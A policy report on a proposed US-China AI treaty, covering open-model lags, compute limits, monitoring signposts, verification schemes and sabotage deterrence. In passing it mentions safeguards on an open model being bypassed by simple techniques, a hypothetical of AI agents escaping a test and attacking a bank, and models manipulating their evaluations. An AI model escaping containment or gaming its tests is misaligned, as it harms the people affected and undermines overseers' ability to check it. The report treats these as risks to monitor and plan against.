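|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Overall scores of flagship models, 2024–2026 | 2–6 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall scores, early 2026 | 4 months on average |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| AISI | Hacking, mid-2026 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

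Developers can tune a model to a public test more easily than to a private one, so the shorter lags probably understate how far open models trail. Open models can also lag further in a single skill than they do on average. When the British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3 in July, the model did not take full control of the target in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks. The best closed models did so in 20 on average (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible reason. If that is right, a model trained on another model's outputs can match its general scores without acquiring all of its dangerous skills.

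All these lags start when a closed model is released to the public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so a capability may exist for longer than the table suggests before anyone can download it.

### How long would a treaty hold?

Suppose a treaty forbids a capability that some closed models already have, and developers of open models carry on as before. The time until anyone can download that capability is

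T = L − a,

where L is the usual lag and a is the time since the first closed model with that capability came out. If T is negative, the capability is already public.

Claude Fable 5.2, the highest-scoring closed model in Raschka's comparison, was available by early November 2026, so a is about one month for a treaty signed in early December. With a lag of two to six months, an open model with the same overall score would appear one to five months after the signing. The table also includes six months for ratification, which is optimistic, since the Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 and has still not taken effect.

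| Lag of open models | Time left at signing | When the treaty takes effect six months later |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2 months | Public for 4 months |
| 4 months | 3 months | Public for 3 months |
| 7 months | 6 months | Just becoming public |
| 10 months | 9 months | 3 months left |

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it described as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks on software from start to finish without human help. It gave access only to trusted defenders. About five months later, Anthropic's researchers reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, also had strong abilities of this kind. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes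 with Z.ai, but CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking. If negotiators had started work on a ban in April, they would have had to finish by September to act before an open model had these abilities.

### Stopping new releases at the source

The calculation changes if the treaty halts training everywhere, because developers of open models would have to stop too. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek are Chinese and Amazon is American, so an agreement between China and the United States would bind the companies behind most of the leading open models. Training their recent models also took well over the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Under the draft, neither company could legally train a successor on that scale.

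This answer is good when a treaty forbids something that does not exist yet. If nobody trains a superintelligence, nobody can publish one, however short the usual lag. The answer is much weaker for a treaty meant to keep existing hacking or biological abilities away from terrorists.

A halt on training would also leave in place finished models that their developers had not yet released. Preventing their release would require a separate rule and good security against theft. Better methods would help training runs that were still legal catch up with older, larger ones. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, close to GPT-5's 150, less than six months after GPT-5 came out and with about an eleventh of GPT-5's estimated training compute. That estimate is speculative, but even a substantial error would not close the gap in compute.

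### States and companies outside the treaty

States that refuse to join are the outsiders most able to train a frontier model from scratch. Some have the money and skilled engineers, and they control the power supply and the police. But most of them lack chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A treaty between those two would leave out about 18 per cent, spread over the rest of the world.

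If the world's 20.2 million frontier chips are divided in the same proportions, 18 per cent is about 3.6 million. Even if countries with 99 per cent of those chips joined the treaty, the remaining countries would have about 36,000. If those chips were as fast as H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 19 hours, or one the estimated size of GPT-5's in less than two months.

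MIRI answers that a coalition of the United States, China and the main chip-making countries could stop outsiders from getting more. The existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also:

- offer states that join supervised access to the coalition's computing clusters, and help poorer ones with the cost of monitoring;
- ban imports of AI services from states that stay out, and put other trade restrictions on them;
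- forbid their own citizens and companies to fund, teach or equip banned research anywhere in the world.

The plan is reasonable for the long term, since a state without new chips would fall further and further behind what the coalition could build if it chose to. But the state's existing chips would take years to wear out, and a forbidden training run may take only weeks. MIRI also concedes that a few researchers who moved to an outside state could greatly speed up that state's work. It thinks a state with few chips might eventually cancel the coalition's advantage in compute by developing better algorithms, but only after many years of research. To keep up with such changes, MIRI's draft lets the treaty's technical body adjust the limits immediately when waiting would be dangerous, unless the Council objects.

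Companies outside the treaty have less protection than states do, because most depend on suppliers and customers in member countries. They could still do great damage by publishing a model. An outside state that trained a dangerous system in secret would endanger other countries only if it used it or lost control of it. A company that published such a system would make it available to people everywhere, including in countries that had obeyed the treaty.

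### Organised groups and individuals

Terrorist organisations, criminal gangs and networks of volunteers have far fewer resources than states. The thousand chips in the table below would cost roughly $31 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, not including power, buildings and staff.

| Activity | Chips | Money | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a model like Kimi K2.5 from scratch | 1,000 H100s for about five and a half months | Tens of millions of dollars | A team that has managed large training runs |
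| Adapt a published model on 100 million tokens | 16 H100s for about 80 minutes | About $500,000 to buy the chips, far less to rent them | An able engineer, and an expert to choose the data |
| Use a published model | A dozen H200s for the largest, or a rented service | A few dollars for many tasks | Little to run it; often a lot to act on its answers |

Some ransomware gangs have extorted tens of millions of dollars from a single victim, so the richest groups might be able to afford to train a model. They would also have to buy a thousand chips without a seller reporting the sale, then house and power the chips for months. A treaty's chip register would make that harder. Volunteers can pool their hardware over the internet, as they did to train Covenant-72B, but that model was years behind the frontier and was trained in public.

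Any group with one or two trained engineers could realistically adapt an open-weight model. Finding the data may be harder. A group that wanted a model to help with weapons would need texts that actually teach the necessary skills, and someone able to recognise such texts.

Merely using a model can already be enough for hacking, because the model can do the whole job on a computer. In the British and American test, Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours. The network had no defenders and raised no alarms, so the result applies to small, badly protected organisations. But attempts are cheap. AISI estimates that an attempt of this length, 100 million tokens, costs $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even if only one attempt in ten succeeded at the higher price, each success would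 cost about $460 on average.

An individual can afford this too. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that using the model through a paid service costs an average of $2.11 per task on its main index. The service can watch for misuse, but someone who wants privacy can run a smaller model at home. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year.

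Biological weapons are different because someone has to do the laboratory work. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the early 1990s, yet it failed to make working biological weapons. It turned to sarin, a nerve agent, and killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI models help with laboratory work. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the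 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not statistically significant.

The models had done far better on written tests than in the laboratory. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. In the laboratory, models often suggested the wrong genetic sequences or materials, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

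The trial is good evidence that access to a model does not by itself give someone a capability, but it does not show that models are harmless. Only nine people finished the core tasks, too few to rule out a sizeable effect. Participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked stages. A combined analysis suggested that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models did better on biology tasks done entirely on a computer than novices with only the internet, and even better than experts.

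The trial also used models from the middle of 2025. Kimi K2.5 matched o3 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, so anyone can now download a model of about that general ability. The best open models have improved a great deal since. The trial did not include trained biologists, who already have the practical skills that the novices lacked, so better advice might help them more. A drafter should not assume that the result still holds for novices in December 2026, or that it ever held for an organised group that could recruit a specialist.

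### What open models give defenders

A treaty that restricted open models would also deprive people who mean no harm of their benefits. AISI points out that users can run such models without sending private data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them not to change without warning. Some safety research needs direct access to a model's parameters. The July letter argued that depending on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since outsiders may be unable to detect faults in them. A ban could also cause diplomatic problems, because countries with no frontier developer may see it as a way to keep them dependent on the United States and China. MIRI's offer of supervised computing would only partly answer that complaint, since the supervisors could withdraw it.

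Defenders use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also cites Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, who calls the claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

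An Epoch AI experiment published in October 2026 supports him on speed. GLM-5.3 used security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders had already found and repaired these flaws, but users were still exposed until the update arrived. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a wave of serious vulnerabilities that month that strained emergency security teams, though he takes the extra effort as a sign that the system is working.

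The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some time to prepare. Defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before an open model had comparable abilities. The extra time helps most when they can fix a weakness quickly. A software company may be able to do so in a few months, but a country probably cannot stockpile vaccines or improve its disease surveillance that fast.

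## Setting signposts and deciding when to act

A treaty's assumptions can weaken even while every member obeys it. For example, researchers may find a more efficient training method, or a company may stop admitting outside testers. To respond in time, the parties need signposts that show such changes early and to agree beforehand which readings they will act on.

Agreeing beforehand on when to act can also make a deal easier. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) notes that some of the dispute about slowing automated AI research comes from different predictions of how fast it will progress. People who disagree about that may still agree on what to do if AI passes a stated threshold. Someone optimistic about verification loses little by accepting a trigger they expect nobody to reach.

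### What makes a good signpost

A signpost should be visible to outsiders, hard for interested parties to manipulate, and likely to change before the assumption fails. A specific reading should trigger a specific action.

The oil company Royal Dutch/Shell found a signpost that did well on the first three counts. It was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic, and its plan assumed that gas prices would stay high. Prices might collapse if the Soviet Union reformed and Western Europe bought more Soviet gas, so Shell's planners listed people who might lead such reforms, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. Dewar and his colleagues recount that Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow in 1985 as his chief economic adviser. The appointment was public and came years before the gas market opened, and Gorbachev had no reason to fake it.

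Much of the later work on signposts concerns flooding. *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals* (Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen, 2018) distinguishes signposts that track an outside cause, such as sea level, from those that track results, such as flood damage. Causes usually give an earlier and clearer signal, but officials find results more convincing. For an AI treaty, the compute needed for a given capability would be a cause, and the discovery of an illegal cluster would be a result. A government that waited for the more convincing evidence might already have missed a forbidden training run.

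Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues (2019), in *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies*, express the value of a signpost as a product:

informativeness = relevance × observability

A signpost's relevance is how closely the thing it tracks follows the assumption, and its observability is how well the data measure that thing. The number of secret data centres is highly relevant but almost impossible to observe. Global chip sales are easy to observe but show little about where the chips went. Because the two factors multiply, a very low score on either makes a signpost nearly useless.

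Companies and governments react to being measured. Once a measurement can trigger action, a developer has a reason to tune its models to the test or to delay publishing an efficient training run. The MIRI draft's limits on research could also cut off data the treaty needs, because fewer people would publish results showing how fast efficiency is improving. Inspectors would need private tests, and access to the restricted research to replace the missing publications.

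### Moving from one policy to the next

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) assumes that any policy may stop working. Planners use a policy until it reaches its tipping point, the conditions under which it no longer meets its objectives, and have the next policy ready by then. They draw the possible sequences on a map like a metro map, where each policy is a line that ends at its tipping point and planners have to switch to another line before then.

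An approximate date is enough for this method. In the Dutch example, existing arrangements for flood safety and fresh water would probably last about 30 years, and modest improvements would add about ten. After that, the government would have to do something larger, such as storing more water in a lake or reducing demand. Planners also look for early choices that block later ones. For instance, an AI treaty that exempted existing small clusters from registration would make it harder to introduce a complete chip register later.

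An AI treaty might start with a limit on the size of unmonitored clusters, backed by declarations and inspections. This policy would reach its tipping point when clusters below the limit could do the forbidden training in a few weeks. The next policy, perhaps a complete chip register with a cap on each state's total, would have to be working before then.

The method also applies to good news. If monitoring equipment withstood hostile tests earlier than expected, the parties could reopen data centres they had shut because nobody could check them.

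### Working back from the deadline

The latest date for a decision is

D = T − L,

where T is the time until the current policy fails and L is the lead time, which is how long its replacement takes to build. If a threshold becomes unenforceable in four years and a chip register takes three years to build, the decision is due within

4 − 3 = 1 year.

The threshold would still be working at that point, so the decision would look premature to anyone who ignored the lead time.

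Four years is close to the 4.2 years it would take for work that now needs 10²⁴ FLOP to need only 10²², if the compute required falls threefold a year. If it falls sixfold a year, the same drop would take only 2.6 years, so the parties would have had to decide on a three-year project about five months ago. If it falls 2.1-fold a year, they have just over three years to decide.

The same reasoning gives a value for the trigger. At threefold a year, the compute needed will fall 27-fold while the register is under construction. To finish before the total fall reaches 100-fold, the parties have to start by the time it reaches

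100 ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7-fold.

A trigger at tenfold would sound cautious and still be too late.

Measuring the change also takes time. If researchers need a year of new models to establish the rate, that uses up the spare year in the first example, so the parties have to decide now on weak evidence. Haasnoot and colleagues suggested in 2018 that weak signals can be enough for research and preparation, while large investments usually require strong ones. The parties could design the register and pass the laws on weak evidence, then wait for stronger evidence before making every owner comply. When the lead time is long and delay would do great harm, they may have to require compliance on weak evidence too.

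### Nine signposts for late 2026

The table turns the four claims about chips, their use, governments and outsiders into a monitoring plan. The triggers are this reference's own proposals, not taken from any treaty or published study. Negotiators should adjust them to the limits they choose and how long their responses would take.

| Signpost | Assumption it tests | Who publishes the data | Reading in late 2026 | Proposed trigger | Action |
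|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled pilots | Inspectors can tell what chips do | Lucid Computing and other builders | No published results from independent attackers | Still none by mid-2028 | Prepare to rely on resident inspectors and shutdowns |
| Unaccounted chips | States can find the chips | Epoch AI | Smuggled chips were about 3% of world compute at the end of 2025 | 5%, or a rise two years running | Audit sales records again; do not rely on limits below 1,000 chips |
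| Chinese chip output | Other states can cut off a violator's supply | Council on Foreign Relations, Epoch AI | Roughly 2–5% of Nvidia's computing power | 10% | Stop relying on supply cut-offs as a penalty |
| Efficient decentralised runs | Forbidden training needs a large site | Developers, Epoch AI | Largest known in May was about half the MIRI limit | A run of 10²⁴ FLOP that wastes less than half its compute | Register smaller clusters; compare cloud companies' records |
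| Compute for a fixed capability | FLOP limits track danger | Epoch AI, university researchers | Falling perhaps tenfold a year, with a range of 2 to 50 | A threefold fall since the parties chose their limits | Recalculate the limits; start building the next policy |
| Open-model lag | Outsiders cannot get forbidden capabilities | AISI, Epoch AI | 4–7 months for hacking | Under 4 months in two reviews running | Make developers test models before publishing weights |
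| Secret state projects | Governments comply, or rivals catch them | Nobody regularly; intelligence agencies hold most evidence | No reliable public count | Two independent kinds of evidence about one site | Ask for an explanation, then demand an inspection |
| Outside access to laboratories | Governments can learn what developers do | METR, developers | METR worked inside Anthropic, which dropped one check | A leading developer refuses or ends access | Compel access by law |
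| Legal power over training | Governments can make developers stop | Legislatures | No US frontier AI law by mid-2026 | Still none when the treaty opens for signature | Delay the treaty's start until the law passes |

The fifth trigger may already have fired for the MIRI limits, which date from August 2025. If the compute needed for the same capability falls threefold a year, it would have fallen more than fourfold by December 2026.

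The trigger for open models also needs an early review. In August 2026 IFP estimated that Chinese and open-weight models usually lagged by around eight months, and expected Chinese organisations to have a model as capable as Claude Mythos by the end of the year. But GLM-5.3 already had strong hacking abilities by September, so a plan to defend against hacking would have started late if it had been timed to the average lag.

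Five of the nine readings depend at least partly on Epoch AI. If several of them worsened together, the cause might be a real change or a single error in Epoch's chip counts or capability index. Raso and colleagues warn that closely related signposts can give a false sense of confirmation. A treaty body should therefore pay for a second, independent set of measurements, especially for the signposts that trigger its most expensive actions.

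### Updating after a missed milestone

Some signposts change the odds of failure without settling the matter. Suppose that a government starts with a 60 per cent belief that verification equipment will be ready when the treaty needs it. The builders then miss a milestone. The government thinks there was a 20 per cent chance of a miss if the work was on track, and a 70 per cent chance if it had stalled. These numbers are illustrative. By Bayes' rule, the belief that the work is on track becomes

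(0.6 × 0.2) ÷ (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.12 ÷ 0.40 = 30 per cent.

Had the builders met the milestone, the same method would have raised the belief to 80 per cent.

A missed milestone is stronger evidence of stalled work if projects on track rarely miss it. Hardware projects often run late even when they are going well. If work on track had a 60 per cent chance of missing the milestone, a miss would lower the belief that work is on track only from 60 to about 56 per cent. A useful milestone is therefore one that healthy projects seldom miss, such as publishing test results by an agreed date, whatever the results are.

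A second miss would lower the belief from 30 to about 11 per cent, but only if it had a separate cause. If one late chip delivery caused both misses, the second would add little evidence. Governments should also keep a separate estimate for each verification mechanism because, as Shih and colleagues point out, the mechanisms vary in maturity.

The less a backup costs, the less the belief must fall before a government should act. A backup that costs C and would prevent a loss of M is worth preparing when the chance of needing it is greater than C ÷ M. If it costs a fifth of the possible loss, it is worth preparing above a 20 per cent chance of failure. In the example, that chance was 40 per cent before the missed milestone, so the government should already have begun preparing such a backup. If the backup costs half the possible loss, it becomes worthwhile only after the miss, when the chance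 of failure reaches 70 per cent.

### False alarms

Even good signposts will sometimes give a false alarm. If each of the nine had a 10 per cent chance of one in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.9⁹ ≈ 61 per cent.

The parties should therefore expect false alarms in most years and make the first response small and easy to reverse, such as an extra audit or a request for records.

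Waiting until two signposts agree makes sense before a drastic action, such as expelling a member or bombing a data centre, but not before starting work on a chip register. Requiring two would cut the chance of a false alarm to about 23 per cent a year, but it would also miss more real failures. If each signpost detects a real failure 80 per cent of the time, both will detect it only 64 per cent of the time.

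### Readings with two explanations

If investigators find fewer smuggled chips, enforcement may have improved or smugglers may have become better at hiding them. To tell which, inspectors could compare total sales with the chips that owners have declared. A shorter lag between closed and open models may mean that open developers are catching up, or that closed developers are holding back their best models for longer. Reported safety incidents will probably rise after New York's reporting law takes effect in January 2027, even if laboratories become no more dangerous.

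Dewar and his colleagues had the same difficulty looking for signs that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman. No single peacekeeping mission could show whether this was happening, so they proposed weighing the cases that supported the idea against those that did not. An AI treaty body could weigh its evidence more fairly if it wrote down what it expected to see under each explanation before it saw the data.

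Sometimes the parties do not need to resolve the ambiguity. Raso and colleagues give the example of a town that will raise its levees if the river swells. Heavier rain or changes in land use could be the cause, but the town only has to measure the river, because it would respond the same way to either. Similarly, a treaty body does not have to know whether better algorithms or better data reduced the compute needed for a capability, since it would need to set new limits either way. A laboratory that ends outside access may be hiding something or may have a real security problem, but in both cases the government needs another way to see what happens inside.

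Someone also has to be responsible for reading the signposts. The Dutch water programme gave that job to a group of ten experts and recorded who would collect the data for each signpost. An AI treaty could copy this, but experts cannot make governments act. On a council where the United States and China must agree, either could block a response by disputing the reading. The parties could avoid this by having each agreed action begin automatically when its trigger is reached, unless the council votes to stop it.

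## Choosing interim arrangements that survive a failed assumption

When a signpost reaches its trigger, the agreed action can start on time only if someone has already prepared it. These preparations are hedges, and they differ mainly in how much verification they still need. Governments that can check almost nothing about each other can still set up a hotline. An agreement about large data centres needs some verification, while joint research helps develop better ways to verify. Threats of sabotage and defences against misuse are for cases where verification has failed.

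### Talking without being able to check

The United States and China have already begun on the least demanding hedges. On 20 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The proposal left out export controls on chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). President Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week, and both governments then published what they had agreed, in texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Both texts announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it, and sets the next exchange for "by November", where the Chinese text has "AI" and "in November".

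Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' next meeting would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) says that Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, but it does not mention a round of the dialogue. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should cover next, still gave November as the date of the next round. By early December, neither government appeared to have confirmed that the round had taken place.

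Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting's other results differ. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Xinhua reports only a general call by Xi to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a wider agreement that Xinhua does not mention. At the same gathering, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A drafter can safely assume that both governments are willing to talk, but not that they are close to accepting limits.

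An incident channel between governments would be useful whichever of a treaty's assumptions had failed. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese bank, a quick message from Washington could stop Beijing from treating the accident as a deliberate attack. The channel needs little more than a secure line and some staff who understand the technology.

However, a government can warn others only about incidents it knows of. A hotline would not have helped in May 2026, when the team that noticed the warning about OpenAI's models did not pass it on. A hotline also works only if the other side answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

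The channel could backfire if a government sent a false warning to excuse an attack, or if officials delayed a true one because it would reveal a secret project. Clear rules would reduce both risks, but few exist yet. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to report (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The public statements also leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

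玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, says the Chinese and US governments still have to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens to a side that fails to report. It adds that without reports, nobody can build a record of cases and learn how the risks are changing. A regular test message would be a sensible addition, since an unanswered test would reveal a broken channel before an emergency did.

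The channel is also politically fragile. The two countries held their first AI talks as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026), so a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt them. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the United States tightened its chip restrictions, which is some evidence that the talks can survive a dispute. The governments have also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026), which might give them a second route for urgent messages.

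**Shared warning signs.** In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that rivals agree on when to slow AI development rather than on how fast to pursue it. Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Her suggested signs include AI doing more research on its own, stronger attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and unusual growth in compute. If the signs indicated that danger was approaching faster than safeguards, each side would slow or pause specified work.

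Agreeing on the warning signs takes almost no verification, and the agreement could still help if a compute limit failed, because the signs concern what models do. A pause is harder to verify because some of the most important evidence is inside the laboratories, such as the estimates that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. A government might hide a bad result to avoid having to stop, or announce an alarming one to make its rival pause. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that countries do better by complying. That aim is reasonable, but it means an agreement to pause needs the partial checks described below.

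Governments can exchange safety research, such as ways to test models, contain agents and investigate incidents, without checking on each other. This helps most when a state is willing to make its developers behave safely but does not know how. The exchange could backfire because some safety knowledge also helps developers build stronger systems or cheat on inspectors' tests. The parties should therefore share methods but keep some of the test questions secret.

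### Agreements about sites that everyone can see

If states cannot find small clusters, they can still make an agreement that covers only large ones. Owners would declare each data centre above a set size, along with its chips, power supply and purpose, and foreign officials would visit to confirm the basic facts. Satellites and electricity records would provide an independent check on sites of 10,000 chips or more.

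Such an agreement has to set its training limit high enough to match what inspectors can see. At 40 per cent utilisation, an undeclared cluster of 10,000 H100s would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in

10²⁷ ÷ (10⁴ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds,

or nearly eight years. It would need less than ten months for 10²⁶ FLOP and about three days for 10²⁴. A cap of 10²⁷ could therefore be credible under these rules, while the MIRI draft's cap could not. The protection would not last. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, work that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today will take 3.7 × 10²⁵ in three years, which the undeclared cluster could supply in about three and a half months.

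Declarations and visits cost less than monitoring what every chip computes. Their main drawbacks are political, since companies would have to admit foreign officials who may also be spies. The visits could collapse after a quarrel, as the exchanges over Russian biological laboratories did in the 1990s. They could also reassure governments too much, since a state might willingly open its civilian data centres because its secret work was elsewhere.

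Harack and colleagues' main schemes need a **jointly verified data centre**, a neutral facility where computers that each side trusts would repeat a sample of a company's work and release only a verdict. This would address the case where neither side trusts the other's equipment or will hand over its secrets, but it would not reveal undeclared chips.

The computing itself need not be expensive. Repeating 0.1 per cent of the work of a site with 100,000 chips would occupy about 100 chips of the same type. Three independent sets of computers would need 300, which at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each comes to

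300 × $31,000 = $9.3 million.

Most of the difficulty comes from the unsolved security problems. A successful attack might expose both countries' secrets at once. A rigged facility would be worse, because it would keep approving forbidden work while everyone believed the work had been checked.

The parties could reduce the danger by starting with models that have no secrets to steal, such as the open ones from DeepSeek and Moonshot. American and Chinese engineers could test those models in a shared facility, practise agreeing on results, and try to break the facility's security without putting either side's best work at risk. The parties would move on to confidential models only if the facility withstood those attacks.

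### Building verification in stages

Shih and colleagues' paper is a small example of cooperation between Chinese and Western researchers. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that works on international AI safety, published it on 24 November 2026. Shih and colleagues first turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. One such claim could be "this site ran no training job above 10²⁶ FLOP in March", rather than "our AI is safe".

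They then discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they consider complementary. Resident auditors are an example of the first, zero-knowledge proofs of the second, and network taps of the third. The distinction helps with hedging because the approaches can fail for different reasons. If attackers break a network tap, auditors can still interview the engineers. A research programme that funded only hardware would lose that protection.

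Joint research mainly guards against the risk that equipment arrives late or that a rival doesn't trust it. The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 worked partly because each side measured a real explosion on the other's territory. An AI version could run the same computing job in both countries and let each team try to falsify the other's readings. The H200, which Amodo's pilot uses, would be a convenient chip for this. AsiaOne reported that Bessent called it the most advanced Nvidia chip that China can buy under licence. He also said that China had ordered few of them while it developed its own chips, so the experiment would have to cover Huawei's chips as well.

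The research would cost little compared with a frontier data centre, but the security risk could be large, because anyone who helps to attack a monitoring system learns how to cheat it. Governments could also use a research programme to look busy while they avoided harder decisions. A fixed date for publishing the first results would make that easier to notice. The paper says that practical arrangements will need further research, testing, and engagement with public authorities and industry, so it sets out a programme of work rather than a system that a treaty could adopt.

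A treaty can also begin with the rules that states can check and add others later. The MIRI draft does this in part. It requires clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents to register by day 10 and smaller ones, down to 100, by day 100, so inspectors can start at the sites where a large training run is easiest, before the search for clusters is complete. Inspectors monitor on site until chips can report their own use.

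Each delay also creates a chance to cheat. A cluster of 900 H100s would not have to register until day 100, which is long enough for three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft bans those runs from the start, but inspectors might not know the cluster existed. Announcing the stages in advance also gives a cheat time to hide chips before its deadline.

A more flexible treaty could tie each stage to evidence as well as to a date. It might cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP on signature and lower the cap once monitoring equipment had survived attacks by both governments. That would stop the treaty from depending on tools that did not yet work. But a state that disliked the lower cap could keep declaring that the equipment had failed, which would make the first stage permanent. Six years of talks failed to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The treaty should therefore give each stage a fallback,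 such as resident inspectors, that takes effect if the equipment is not ready by a set date.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of restraint that needs no treaty. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate the world with AI, because the attempt would threaten its own survival whether the rival succeeded or lost control of the system. If every power expects this, none has much reason to try. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, and think it already describes the position of the leading powers.

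Sabotage could begin with spying and covert tampering, then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, with bombing as the last resort. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these steps clear to one another and to build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. The threat of sabotage is a hedge in case a state refuses inspections or keeps breaking the rules after inspectors catch it.

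A saboteur still has to know that a project exists, where it is and how it works, so nobody can disable an undiscovered cluster of 1,000 chips. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but its designers needed detailed information about the equipment at one plant, and Iran replaced the machines. David Abecassis, who later helped to write the MIRI draft, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the threat of sabotage does not yet meet the usual conditions for deterrence, partly because there is no clear line that all rivals could see someone crossing.

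Poor intelligence would also lead to attacks on innocent projects. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its rival has a forbidden project. It then receives a report of a kind that it would get 80 per cent of the time if the project existed and 10 per cent of the time if it did not. The chance that the project is real becomes

(0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 47 per cent.

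These figures are illustrative, but an attack based on this evidence would be slightly more likely to hit an innocent site than a guilty one. If the two states were the United States and China, that mistake could start a war between nuclear powers. Even an accurate attack can make the problem worse. The bombing of Osirak set off a covert weapons programme in Iraq, and a state that feared sabotage would have a reason to disperse its chips and put them underground.

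Supporters can reply that the threat does not have to work every time. A developer that suspects tampering has to check its code, data and staff more carefully, which slows it down, and a government that expects to lose an expensive data centre may decide not to build it. This argument is strongest for covert sabotage of a few huge sites and gets weaker as the compute needed for dangerous work falls.

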